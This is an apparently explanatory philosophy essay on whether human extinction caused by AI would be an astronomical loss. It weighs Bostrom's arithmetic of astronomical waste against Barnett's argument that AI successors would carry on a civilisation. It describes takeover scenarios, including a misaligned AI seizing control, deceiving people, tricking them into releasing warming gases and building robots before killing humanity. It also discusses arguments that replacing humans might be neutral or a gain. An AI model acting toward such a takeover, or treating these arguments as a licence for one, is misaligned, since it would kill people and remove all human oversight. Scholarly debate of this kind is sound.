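# Is human extinction by AI an astronomical catastrophe? The fixed-size argument and the replacement objection

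## Bostrom's argument about the size of the future

Would the deaths of the roughly eight billion people alive today be the same kind of loss as the end of all future life, or a far smaller one?

Philosophers took up the question during the Cold War. In 1984 the British philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the second would also prevent nearly all of human history. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years.

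Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, shares this view and quotes the passage in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). His best-known attempt to put numbers on it is *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Bostrom observes that suns are heating empty space and that usable energy is draining away, when an advanced civilisation could use those resources to support people living good lives. Each year of delay therefore has an opportunity cost in lives that could have been lived, which he calls "astronomical waste". Later writers often extend the phrase to the loss if humanity dies out and the resources are never used. The encyclopedia-style entry *Astronomical waste* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, documents this shift in meaning.

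### Counting the lives

The 2003 paper gives two estimates of how many people the resources of space could support. Both are based on the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxy groups that includes the Milky Way, and on an assumed count of roughly 10^13 (ten trillion) stars in it.

The cautious estimate allows only biological humans. Suppose that an average star could sustain 10^10 of them, ten billion, a little more than the Earth's present population. Then:

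10^13 stars × 10^10 people per star = 10^23 people

*How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry 2021) puts the number of people who have ever lived at about 100 billion. The settled supercluster would hold a trillion times that number at any one moment.

Ten billion people per star is a generous assumption if most stars have no habitable planet. In a note to the 2013 article, Bostrom assumed one habitable planet per thousand stars and a billion people per planet. This lowers the supercluster's population to 10^19, which is ten thousand times smaller than the first estimate but still more than a billion times the number of people now alive. He can therefore say that the exact figures hardly matter.

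The larger estimate allows minds that run on computers. Bostrom takes from the futurist Robert Bradbury the figure that one star, surrounded by computing machinery on the scale of a planet, could power 10^42 operations per second. All the stars together would then supply 10^55. A human brain performs perhaps 10^17 operations per second or fewer, and simulating enough of an environment to make the experience convincing adds little. So:

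10^55 operations per second ÷ 10^17 per mind = 10^38 minds

If a life lasts about a century, that makes 10^38 lives per century. Bostrom wanted a lower bound, so he didn't use the higher figure of 10^46 lives per century, which the astronomer Milan Ćirković had estimated from the rate at which entropy increases. That figure assumes a civilisation could use all the lost entropy, and no known technology comes close to doing so.

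The figure of 10^23 is the population at one time, like the eight billion people on Earth today, not the total number of future lives. If each person lives for a century and the civilisation lasts a billion years, ten million such populations follow one another, for a total of 10^30 lives. Over the same billion years, 10^38 simulated lives per century add up to 10^45.

Humanity might also reach beyond the Virgo Supercluster. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that radio signals from Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10^21 stars, some two hundred million times as many as the supercluster contains. Bostrom kept to the supercluster because it was big enough for his argument, and because a larger region is more likely to have other inhabitants by the time anyone from Earth arrives.

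Other estimates vary enormously. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Hilary Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that the most important feature of what people do today is its effect on the far future. Their scenarios range from 10^14 future lives, if humans stay on Earth for about as long as a typical mammal species lasts, to 10^45, if digital minds fill the Milky Way. They argue that any reasonable expected total is at least 10^24, because the biggest scenarios dominate the average. Even a 0.01 percent chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way contributes 10^32 lives. Someone who gives such scenarios zero probability gets a much smaller total. People may also choose to have fewer children than space could support. Greaves and MacAskill mention the conjecture that population will shrink for a very long time after 2100, since richer societies have fewer children.

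### Why safety outweighs speed

Bostrom rejects haste, although these numbers seem to support it. With 10^23 people to a century, each second of delay means over ten trillion fewer lives. But a civilisation that hurries may never reach that future, because it may first fall to an existential risk, a danger that could end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently ruin its prospects.

Suppose that a civilisation, once it has spread, produces value at a steady rate for T years. A delay of d years then costs the fraction d/T of the whole. Lowering the probability of existential catastrophe by p gains, in expectation, the fraction p of the whole. The two balance when

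d/T = p, or d = p × T

If the future lasts a billion years and p is one percentage point, d is 0.01 × 1,000,000,000, or ten million years. Counting lives gives the same answer. One percent of 10^30 lives is 10^28, and each year of delay loses 10^21, so the two are equal at 10^7 years. Bostrom writes "over" ten million years because galaxies last for billions. The delays anyone could realistically cause or prevent last years or decades, so for a utilitarian almost any effect on the risk matters more than the effect on the date.

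The comparison between reducing existential risk and avoiding delay depends only on the length of the future. A percentage point of risk is worth the same delay whether the supercluster holds 10^19 people or 10^38, because the value of both grows in proportion to the population. The number of people does matter when reducing risk is compared with ordinary good works. Assuming that humanity never leaves Earth and that a billion people live here for a billion years, Bostrom calculates 10^16 future lives. Cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is then worth a hundred million lives.

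The weak point is the assumption about how long humanity will survive. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, David Thorstad (2023) objects that calculations like this treat existential risk as a danger humanity has to survive only once, when such risks recur every century. For humanity to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk per century would have to stay at about two in a million. Many of the writers who worry about these risks put this century's risk at fifteen to twenty percent.

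If the risk instead stayed at 1 percent per century forever, humanity could expect to last roughly ten thousand years. By the same formula, a percentage point would then be worth about a hundred years of delay rather than ten million.

Bostrom answers that the danger should fall steeply once people live in many self-sustaining colonies. A disaster on one planet could then no longer kill everyone, and a mature civilisation would have fewer dangerous technologies left to discover. Thorstad's paper largely sets aside this possibility, the "time of perils" hypothesis. The ten million years depend on something like this hypothesis being true. It seems plausible for asteroids and plagues, but is less obviously true of hazards that could travel from one colony to the next.

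### What the argument assumes about value

To turn this count of lives into an amount of value, Bostrom needs some ethical assumptions. Value must add up across people, so that a happy person counts for no less because billions of others are happy too, and later lives must count as much as earlier ones. He also needs the future lives to be worth living.

Bostrom thinks the first two conditions can be relaxed. For example, diversity may be part of what is good, and each extra billion people may add less of it than the last. The conclusion still holds as long as a significant part of value adds up. He also allows for some discounting of later goods, though the argument seems able to tolerate only a little. At a constant rate of one percent a year, a life ten thousand years from now counts for about 10^43 times less than a life today, which is enough to cancel even the estimate of 10^38.

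Bostrom calls it a weak assumption that future lives would be worth living. People commonly suppose that most present lives are worthwhile, and a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could surely provide at least minimally good conditions. But a civilisation able to provide good lives might pursue other goals instead.

Total utilitarianism fits these assumptions most closely. It holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of welfare, regardless of who has it or when they live. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023), in *Population Ethics*, write the value of a population as N × Q, the number of individuals times their average quality of life. A hundred people at welfare level 10 and two hundred at level 5 both come to 1,000, so the theory ranks the two worlds equally. The formula also makes it good in itself to create a happy person, and an empty supercluster counts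 as a loss only if that is true.

The theory implies that a world with enough people whose lives are barely worth living is better than any paradise of fixed size. Parfit named this well-known problem the repugnant conclusion. One way to avoid it is to rank outcomes by average welfare alone. Then 10^23 people are no better than ten people with the same average, and the astronomical total no longer counts. Chappell and colleagues argue that a long future would still matter on this view, because later generations would probably raise the average. Few moral philosophers hold the view, partly because it can imply that adding people in agony improves a world whose inhabitants are in slightly worse agony. Still, *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) observes that the astronomical scale of the far future most plausibly comes from the number of individuals in it, so Bostrom's argument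 depends heavily on how a theory treats numbers.

The sum also depends on which beings count as moral patients, meaning beings whose welfare or preferences matter for their own sake. A child is a moral patient, a dog very probably is, and a pocket calculator is not. The estimate of 10^23 includes only biological humans, so it raises no difficulty here. The estimate of 10^38 depends on the assumption that simulated people would be moral patients, as biological people are. Greaves and MacAskill make a similar assumption when they use "human" for any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even if those descendants belong to another species or are not biological.

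### If only existing people count

Someone can accept all the arithmetic and still deny that an empty universe is a loss. On a person-affecting view, what matters is how people fare who exist or will exist anyway, and creating additional people is not a benefit worth pursuing for its own sake. Chappell and colleagues quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that "we are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." On this view, extinction is terrible for the eight billion who die, but the absence of the 10^30 who never live does not make it worse.

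On this view, Bostrom calculated in 2003, sudden extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each of the six billion people then alive, or 240 billion years of life. With eight billion people, it would be 320 billion. He put a disaster of that size in the same broad range as world poverty, hunger and disease. He concluded that reducing existential risk would then be a "very important but not completely dominating concern", and that where to put one's effort would depend on detailed calculations of where it would do the most good.

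A case from the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre shows how a person-affecting view differs from total utilitarianism. We can either save 100 million people from malaria or remove a 10 percent chance of a nuclear war that would kill everyone. Ten percent of eight billion is 800 million, so both views favour preventing the war. If the chance of war were 1 percent, the expected number of existing people saved would fall to 80 million, and the person-affecting view would favour saving people from malaria. A total utilitarian who counts 10^30 future lives would still choose to prevent the war even if its chance were one in a trillion.

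Some people now living, however, might survive long enough to enjoy the resources of space if researchers find a way to halt ageing. Bostrom thought it overconfident to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs below 1 percent. If they did survive that long, the stakes for existing people could be astronomical too. But existing people would want speed as well as safety, since they can't benefit from a technology that arrives after they die. Bostrom (2026) discusses this trade-off at length in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

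### Extinction by AI

Bostrom's 2003 argument doesn't depend on what kills humanity. If an asteroid does, no one is left to use the stars' energy, and the loss is the one Bostrom calculated. The case is less straightforward for misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from what its makers or humanity want.

In the standard scenario, as Greaves and MacAskill describe it, people build a system with human-level abilities, which designs better versions of itself and soon far exceeds human intelligence. Resources and security help it achieve its aims, whatever they are, so it has an incentive to take control and to eliminate or permanently suppress the people who might interfere. Bostrom's toy example of such an aim is making as many paperclips as possible. The system also has a reason to settle the stars, because more matter and energy help with almost any large project, and a large workforce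 would help too. Greaves and MacAskill therefore expect the number of future beings in these scenarios to be very large, though almost all of them might be AIs.

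## The argument that AI extinction is a loss of fixed size

If AIs settled the stars after killing everyone on Earth, the supercluster would not stay empty. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Matthew Barnett (2024) takes this as a reason to doubt that Bostrom's argument applies to AI. Barnett used to work at Epoch, which studies trends in AI, and later cofounded the AI startup Mechanize. He opposes most proposals to slow AI down.

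He compares extinction by AI with a giant asteroid strike, which would leave nobody to build anything afterwards. An AI that killed everyone would still be there to pursue its own projects, and human civilisation would be replaced by "merely an AI civilization".

Bostrom weighed reducing the chance of catastrophe against starting to settle space earlier. In a February 2024 post in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, Barnett argued that this comparison works for what he calls a "pure x-risk", one that determines whether anyone settles the universe. He argued that AI safety work may only affect who the settlers are and what they value, leaving the chance of settlement about the same. He also doubts that anyone today can predictably shape those values for billions of years.

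### The four premises

The argument comes out most clearly as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Extinction has astronomical weight because of the future it prevents, not because of the deaths.
2. An AI able to kill everyone would probably continue and expand a civilisation.
3. An impartial view gives no extra weight to a being's species or physical material.
4. The AI future is worth about as much as the human one.

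Therefore extinction by AI costs the lives of the eight billion people now alive, and the astronomical part of the loss disappears.

Premise 1 comes directly from Parfit and Bostrom. Longtermists, who prioritize the far future, often apply it to every cause of extinction. As Truthdig's *The Bright Side of Extinction* summarizes their view, extinction would be extremely terrible "independent of how it comes about" because it would prevent trillions of "digital people" from ever living. But this independence doesn't follow. If the loss consists of digital people who never live, its size depends heavily on whether whatever kills humanity also prevents digital people, and an AI takeover might produce them in enormous numbers.

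Total utilitarians already hold premise 3. Hedonistic utilitarians count any conscious being, and preference utilitarians count any being with preferences. Neither theory requires the being to want what people want. Barnett adds that it is arbitrary to treat a mind differently because it is made of silicon rather than carbon, or was produced by deep learning rather than natural selection. But impartiality only determines how to count welfare once it exists. Someone who favours no country can still find that people in one country live longer and suffer less than people in another. Similarly, an impartial observer might conclude that the AI future contains far less welfare than the human one, or none.

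Premise 4 therefore needs its own support. Barnett considers two reasons why AIs that share human preferences ("aligned" AIs) might lead to a better future than AIs that don't. First, aligned AIs might be more likely to be conscious. He sees little reason to think so, because both kinds would be sophisticated minds with similar training, and he suspects that consciousness arises naturally in such minds. Second, aligned AIs would inherit a human wish to fill the universe with happy beings. He finds this reason weak because few people have that wish. He thinks people who bring conscious creatures into existence mostly do so for some other purpose, as farmers do when they raise animals for meat. He concludes that for a total utilitarian the value of alignment work is very uncertain and "plausibly approximately neutral".

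### A strong conclusion and a weak one

The strong conclusion above, that extinction by AI would end eight billion lives but cause no astronomical loss, does not follow from the first three premises alone. Those premises can all be true even if the AIs that settle every star feel nothing and have no preferences that matter morally. The supercluster would then contain no welfare, just as it would after extinction by an asteroid, and the loss would be as large as the one Bostrom describes.

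Premise 4 can also fail in the other direction. Barnett points out that unaligned AIs might turn resources into welfare more efficiently than humans would, in which case utilitarianism might even favour creating them if this led to human extinction. The stakes would again be astronomical, but replacing humans would be a gain rather than the loss Bostrom described. The loss has a fixed size only if the two futures are almost exactly equal in value, because at this scale even a small proportional difference would be astronomical.

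The weak conclusion is that nobody can simply assume that extinction by AI would be an astronomical loss. If an asteroid kills everyone, it follows that the future is lost. If AI kills everyone, the AIs might well carry on, and the value of what they would build is an open question. Anyone who still claims an astronomical loss has to explain why the AI future would be worth less. As Barnett put it in February 2024, "You generally need additional assumptions." The weak conclusion seems right, because an argument that multiplies the probability of extinction by AI by 10^30 human lives is incomplete if it ignores what the AIs do next.

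Barnett has defended both conclusions. His 2024 post mostly keeps to the weak one, but a year later he wrote in his thread that extinction by AI "would likely not be astronomically bad", which is the strong one qualified by "likely". One commenter on the 2024 post agreed that alignment work might be neutral, or even harmful, by total utilitarian standards, but objected that the post encouraged scepticism about slowing AI and then defended only a thesis too modest to support it. That objection seems fair as far as the far future is concerned, because the weak conclusion shows that a familiar argument is incomplete but leaves open whether AI extinction would be an astronomical loss.

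### The loss that remains

Neither conclusion makes extinction acceptable. In February 2025 David Mathers objected in Barnett's thread that the posts seemed to drift between several ideas, including that extinction might be fine if it led to higher utility. Barnett answered that it would be "a devastating tragedy if every human being died". He considers everyone's death "still incredibly awful, but not on a cosmic scale".

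Barnett's "incredibly" reflects his concern for the people now alive as individuals. Total utilitarianism wouldn't justify the word, since eight billion lives would hardly change a sum of 10^30, but Barnett isn't a strict total utilitarian. He thinks extinction by AI would be bad mainly because everyone now alive would die, though he doesn't consider this far worse than the same people dying of ageing over the coming decades. This comparison is also why he gives so much weight to the deaths that a delay might cause.

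In 2025 Barnett also granted that a utilitarian could propose "a different rationale for pausing AI" from the usual one. For example, someone might hold that consciousness is largely limited to biological organisms and would arise in machines only under special conditions, such as in a faithful digital copy of a human mind. Replacing humans with AI would then leave a universe with little or no welfare. Barnett calls this view "logically coherent" but "deeply unconvincing".

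### The charge of attachment to the species

Barnett objects that people who make the usual case for delay seldom argue that the AI future would contain less welfare. As he describes them, they treat preventing extinction as so important that almost any delay is worthwhile if it slightly lowers the chance of losing control. He infers that their concern is the continuation of the human species. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* he calls this view "human species preservationism" and rejects it as speciesist, because it rules out from the start that an AI civilisation could have equal worth.

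To show what the view implies, Barnett imagines delaying a cure for ageing by a hundred years, causing billions of early deaths, to lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. A preservationist would accept the trade, but so would a total utilitarian who thinks the AI future would be nearly worthless. By Bostrom's estimate, a one-point reduction is worth ten million years of delay. We therefore can't tell from someone's willingness to make the trade whether they are devoted to the species or simply reject premise 4.

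Barnett also polled his Twitter followers, mostly effective altruists, on whether they would let three groups immigrate through a portal from another universe: humans very similar to us, people who care only about their families, and people who care only about maximising paperclips. In early results, respondents were much more willing to admit the humans like us, and Barnett could see no defensible reason for this except partiality to humanity. But the people in all three groups look and act like humans, and he specified that all were biological, so the poll tests attitudes to values more than attitudes to species. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who argued with him in the thread, said he would be almost as happy with very strange aliens who had something like morality and altruism as with ordinary humans.

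A survey of the effective altruism community, which David Moss reported in the same thread in February 2025, gives better evidence. About 47 percent of respondents disagreed that most of the expected value in the future comes from the experiences of digital minds or other non-biological beings, and 22 percent agreed. Among those who ranked AI risk as a top priority, 30 percent disagreed and 37 percent agreed. The people most worried about AI were thus more likely than respondents overall to place most future value in non-biological minds, which is surprising if attachment to *Homo sapiens* drives the worry. But the question did not distinguish digital minds that people create on purpose from AIs that have seized the world, so a respondent could look forward to digital minds and still dread a takeover.

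When Greenblatt told Barnett that partiality wasn't the reason for the disagreement, Barnett admitted he had exaggerated a bit, but he still thinks partiality explains a large part of it. Even if it does, many people would say that attachment to humanity isn't a bad reason to oppose replacement.

### Ignorance in both directions

Barnett's other answer to his critics is that nobody knows enough about AI civilisation to call it worse than human civilisation, since it might be far less valuable or far more. At the end of his case for premise 4, he says that aligning AI with human preferences could be good or bad by total utilitarian standards, and that he sees no strong reason to think good is more likely. He also suspects a double standard, saying in the thread that people trust humanity because of its potential to do good but don't extend the same trust to AIs, although the human record includes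 slavery, genocide and factory farming.

This kind of ignorance supports the weak conclusion but does little for the strong one. Suppose the AI future is equally likely to be worth nothing or twice as much as the human future. The two futures then have the same expected value, so a total utilitarian who considers only the long run has no reason to prefer either. But extinction by AI would be equally likely to eliminate the future's entire value or double it, so the loss would not be fixed at eight billion lives.

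The average also needs defending. Suppose instead that the AI future is equally likely to be worth nothing and to be worth a fifth more than the human future. It is still as likely to be better as worse, but its expected value is only 60 percent of the human future's, and the missing 40 percent is astronomical. To derive premise 4 from ignorance, Barnett would have to show that the possible gains are as large as the possible losses, as well as equally likely.

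Barnett regards the long-term effects of both safety research and faster AI as very speculative. In practice, he tends to favor the heuristic of doing what is better in the short term while keeping the long-term consequences in mind. That may be a sensible way to act when so much is unknown, but it leaves open whether the AI future is worth as much as the human one.

### When no civilisation follows

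So far the argument assumes that some civilisation survives. Premise 2 is only a claim about what would probably happen, and it could fail in several ways.

If AI still depends on people to run power stations, mines and chip factories, the machines might stop soon after the people die. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes a milestone for independence from humans: an AI population that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without them. In January 2026 she thought this was plausible within five to ten years. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* she explains that such AI would need factories, mines, chip plants and robots to operate them all, with no physical or mental labour from humans. If a plague killed every human, these systems would keep running and repair themselves.

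Cotra's plague shows that the asteroid contrast depends on whether anything that can build a civilisation survives. The cause of death matters only because it affects that. Once self-sufficient AI exists, a natural plague that killed all humans would also leave a civilisation behind, and by Barnett's four premises it too would be a loss of fixed size. Before then, even extinction by AI could leave nothing that can build a civilisation, as an asteroid would.

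Premise 2, however, is about AIs able to kill everyone, and there is some reason to expect that such AIs could look after themselves. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined how AI might cause extinction through nuclear war, a pandemic or deliberate heating of the climate. According to The Sociable, RAND's report lists four requirements for a true extinction threat: the AI must have the objective of causing extinction, access to key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to survive without human maintainers. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who presented the work, concluded that a plan lacking any of the four would fail.

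The requirement to survive without maintainers makes sense for a pandemic, since the AI would have to hunt down isolated groups of survivors after most of its human technicians were dead. It is less convincing for heating. Vermeer says that a few hundred megatons of certain gases could warm the Earth enough to leave nowhere for humans to live. If an AI tricked people into making and releasing the gases, the gases would go on trapping heat even if the AI broke down soon afterward.

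Destruction generally takes less ability than construction. Barnett argues that an AI too weak to make people rich or extend their lives would also be too weak to wipe them out. A commenter replied that a fairly ordinary language model inside a nuclear command system could cause millions or billions of deaths without being able to build much. The commenter meant a catastrophe short of extinction, so the example doesn't refute premise 2, but it does weaken the inference that an AI able to kill people could also carry on afterward.

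An AI with long-range plans would have strong reason to avoid dying with the humans it killed. Existential Risk Observatory's reply to RAND, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, argues that an AI would probably keep control once humans had lost it, and would then have billions of years to carry out its plans. Before killing humans, it could build the robots it needed to survive without them. In another forum post, Ajeya Cotra describes a stage at which countries rely wholly on automated armies and AI could trivially take over the world, which she places "well past the point of barely self-sufficient AI". The risk that both humans and AIs die out therefore comes mostly from AIs that are reckless or confused, or that act before they can support themselves. In Barnett's thread, Greenblatt estimates that this outcome makes up a small fraction of existential risk.

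Even if only a small fraction of AI extinctions left a dead planet, the expected loss would be astronomical. If the fraction were one in a thousand, the expected loss would be a thousandth of 10^30 lives, or 10^27. Greenblatt adds that intelligent life would probably evolve again within 300 million years, which makes a dead planet less final. But that would be equally true if an asteroid had caused the extinction.

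The word "civilisation" is also open to doubt. Another commenter on Barnett's 2024 post suggested that people who expect disaster from AI usually picture a single process optimising for some goal, with no place for joy, curiosity or friendship, and wouldn't call this a civilisation. If such a process filled the supercluster with machinery, premise 2 would be true only in a weak sense, and the argument would depend even more on premise 4.

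Finally, the AIs might survive but never leave the solar system. Greaves and MacAskill's reason for expecting expansion applies to large projects, and an AI might have a small one, such as keeping one system running undisturbed. If its civilisation stayed around the Sun, it would use one of the supercluster's 10^13 stars, and nearly all of the waste that Bostrom described would still happen, however happy the machines were. Barnett thinks millions of AIs are more likely to compete for control than a single one is to rule. If so, they are less likely to all stay, because a single group could begin settling space unless the others stopped it.

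## Whether replacement by AI meets the definition of existential catastrophe

Writers on AI risk usually call human extinction an existential catastrophe. Replacement is an outcome in which humans die out or permanently lose control and AI systems carry on a civilisation. If the term "existential catastrophe" also covers replacement, Bostrom's case for prioritising existential risk would seem to apply. Barnett's argument would then fail on a point of definition.

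*Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Most later writers start from this definition, and Bostrom used the same words in *Astronomical Waste* a year later. In 2013 Bostrom changed both halves. The first became "premature extinction", because extinction at the heat death of the universe, after humanity has achieved much of what it could, is not a catastrophe. Bostrom also reworded the second half as "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development".

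The word "desirable" was new to the definition, though Bostrom had used it in 2002 to describe one type of existential disaster, the "shriek", in which an advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable. The addition matters for AI because potential alone could mean the capacity to do anything at all, and unfeeling machines that filled the Virgo Supercluster would have plenty of that. The 2003 paper equates safety with the probability that someone eventually colonises space, a test those machines would pass. Bostrom can hardly have intended this, since he assumed that the colonists' lives would be worth living, an assumption the 2013 wording no longer depends on.

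### Whether AI counts as Earth-originating intelligent life

An event that kills every human might not meet the first half of the definition if AIs went on to build a civilisation, because those AIs would be intelligent and would come from Earth. Bostrom's 2013 article uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life. A note suggests that "intelligent" means capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture, and doesn't mention consciousness. AIs that could run and improve their own mines and chip plants would presumably qualify.

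Bostrom chose the broad phrase because he saw no reason to think that the boundaries of a biological species match what we have reason to value. This counts against the objection that a machine isn't alive. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where he worked, says that if people merged with intelligent machines or replaced themselves with them, this would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe, although it might be one if the new beings had a far lower quality of life than humans.

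Bostrom was less consistent in 2002, when he listed badly programmed superintelligence under both "bangs" and "shrieks". In a bang, Earth-originating intelligent life suddenly goes extinct. His example is a machine that, asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns the whole solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. In a shriek, the machine takes over and pursues its faulty goals. Read literally, the definition of a bang doesn't fit, because the superintelligence outlives the humans, so only "shrieks" applies. In a note to the paper, Bostrom allows that a superintelligence might itself be a form of "posthumanity", his word for a society of greatly enhanced beings.

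Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, adds sentience, the capacity to feel, to the first half of the definition, so that it concerns the extinction of life that is both intelligent and sentient. She does so because she thinks humans are special among the Earth's species for their intelligence and their high capacity for well-being. If unfeeling AIs killed everyone, such life would have died out, whatever the AIs went on to build. But Greaves says in a footnote that even this need not be a catastrophe, because unfeeling AIs might create large numbers of other beings who live very good lives. She ultimately cares about whether the long future contains many such beings.

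The 2013 article also sorts existential catastrophes into four classes, according to what happens to humanity in the broad sense:

- In human extinction, it dies out before reaching technological maturity, which means nearly as much productive power and control over nature as is feasible.
- In permanent stagnation, it survives but never reaches maturity.
- In flawed realization, it reaches maturity but achieves only a small part of the possible value, and nobody can put this right.
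- In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them.

A superintelligent machine civilisation would count as mature even if it left most of its powers unused, because Bostrom requires only that the technologies be within easy reach. So AIs that could settle the galaxy but preferred to stay near the Sun would not have stagnated. If their choice were a catastrophe, it would count as a flawed realization.

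Bostrom observes that the first two classes rest on purely descriptive criteria and the last two on normative ones. An observer with no ethical views could establish that all intelligent life on Earth had died out, but not that a thriving machine civilisation was a waste. If replacement by capable AI is an existential catastrophe at all, it will nearly always fall into one of the two normative classes.

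### Humanity's potential

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord drops the first half of the definition and calls an existential catastrophe "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This still covers extinction, which destroys that potential too. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* collects Ord's explanations of the phrase. He focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons and argument, but he also counts any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to as part of "humanity". The philosophy paper *‘Humanity’* points out that he also treats humanity as more than a collection of humans.

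Greaves considers Ord's definition essentially equivalent to Bostrom's. That is true for asteroids and plagues, but the two might diverge for AI. An AI that was brilliant at engineering but indifferent to every moral consideration would be intelligent life in Bostrom's sense but not a moral agent in Ord's. If such systems killed us and then lived happily in enormous numbers, humanity in Ord's sense would be gone, although the universe would contain a great deal of welfare. In a post, Convergence Analysis interprets Ord's definition as concerning the potential of humanity or its "descendants" to cause morally valuable outcomes, and one could argue that humans had caused this valuable outcome, if only by accident. Convergence Analysis also accepts that an existential catastrophe might, in theory, not be bad at all.

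The definition also depends on what "potential" means. If it means the value of the best future still possible, then hardly anything destroys it, because some tiny chance of recovery almost always remains. Greaves imagines a worldwide dictatorship that has a 1 percent chance of falling. The best future is still possible, yet she thinks the takeover should count as an existential catastrophe. She concludes that potential is best understood as expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. An event is then an existential catastrophe if it removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. She suggests that either 50 or 90 percent would be a reasonable threshold. A takeover that left a future worth 40 percent of what we could otherwise expect would remove 60 percent of the expected value, so it would be an existential catastrophe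 under the 50 percent threshold but not under the 90 percent one.

To measure these fractions, Greaves takes the value of humanity's future to be whatever would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* uses a similar benchmark when it describes an existential catastrophe as one that makes the future roughly as bad as human extinction. This benchmark works well for an asteroid. But if AIs could carry on after us, the long-run future might lose nearly all its value when every human died or, as Barnett argues, not much of it. The benchmark is only usable if "extinction" also means the end of our machine successors.

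### Four cases

Whether a particular future counts as an existential catastrophe can depend on the wording of the definition. The table below also includes the everyday meaning, the extinction of *Homo sapiens*. IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* reports that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research centre in Cambridge, used a definition like this on its website, and argues that this usage is more common.

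| Is it an existential catastrophe? | Everyday meaning | 2002 and 2003 wording | 2013 wording | Ord's wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans die and a flourishing AI civilisation follows | Yes | No | No | No, if the AIs are moral agents |
| Humans die and a worthless AI civilisation follows | Yes | Yes, if "potential" means potential for value | Yes | Yes |
| Humans survive as a protected remnant under a worthless AI civilisation | No | Yes, if "potential" means potential for value | Yes | Yes |
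| Humans hand over willingly to successors they endorse | Yes, if humans then die out | Only if the successors' future is mostly wasted | Only if the successors' future is mostly wasted | Only if the successors' future is mostly wasted |

The hardest case to accept is the flourishing AI civilisation, because every human being might die by violence without an existential catastrophe occurring by Bostrom's definition. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that the definition is too narrow because it excludes genocides and world wars. The objection is stronger if the definition can also exclude the murder of eight billion people. Bostrom had written in 2002 that calling a disaster endurable for humanity as a whole doesn't make it acceptable or minor. That is a fair defence of a technical term, but anyone who wants to condemn this outcome has to appeal to something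 other than the definition.

A worthless AI civilisation is much easier to classify, because the 2013 article's example of flawed realization is a world in which machines replace biological minds but lack consciousness. Bostrom describes such a future as wealthy and capable, yet in a relevant sense uninhabited.

The protected remnant comes from William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, who argue in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) that human extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for existential catastrophe. They imagine a misaligned superintelligence that takes control and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves *Homo sapiens* as we have conserved giant pandas. Humanity survives, but nearly everything Bostrom hoped for is lost. Even if the remnant numbered ten billion and lived well, it would be one ten-trillionth of the 10^23 people in his cautious estimate. The definition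 therefore puts this future in the same category as one in which everybody dies, although the two would be very different for the people alive at the time.

This case shows that an existential catastrophe doesn't require extinction. The same paper also gives a reason to think extinction isn't sufficient for one, because an AI revolution that killed every human would not end the civilisation that humans began. The paper infers that caring only about that civilisation's survival would not lead someone to work on AI alignment, which Ord ranks as the highest priority. This doesn't contradict Bostrom's claim that every premature extinction of humanity is an existential catastrophe, because by "humanity" he means all Earth-originating intelligent life, while the paper means the human species.

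Under Bostrom's definition, a handover to AI could be an existential catastrophe even if humans approved of it. He imagines a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might choose a future that looked best but was dismally flawed. People could make the same mistake about their successors, for instance by endorsing machines that seemed happy but felt nothing. Bostrom doesn't treat permanent refusal as safe either, since he suggests that closing off every possibility of transforming human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe.

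If the successors turned out well, the definition would classify the handover and the violent takeover the same way. The classification depends only on how much potential is lost, not on whether the humans consented or were killed.

### The value judgment in the definition

In Salon (2023), the philosopher Émile Torres complains that when writers in this tradition speak of avoiding human extinction, they don't mean what most people would suppose, the disappearance of our species entirely and forever. This difference creates a danger of equivocation, as in this argument: existential catastrophes destroy astronomical value; the extinction of humans by AI is an existential catastrophe; therefore it destroys astronomical value. The first premise is plausible if "existential catastrophe" has Bostrom's 2013 meaning, but the second seems obvious only if it has the everyday one.

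*Democratising Risk* argues that ambiguous definitions can hide moral assumptions, and recommends studying extinction separately from the ethics of extinction. This separation is useful for AI because we need different evidence to judge whether AI will kill everyone and how good the aftermath would be.

Bostrom argues that we have reason to prevent an event if we are unsure whether it would be bad but sure that it wouldn't be good. Replacement may meet the first condition, since nobody knows whether the AIs would have lives worth living. But this appeal to caution lets us avoid the second question only if we are also sure that replacement wouldn't be good, and Barnett isn't.

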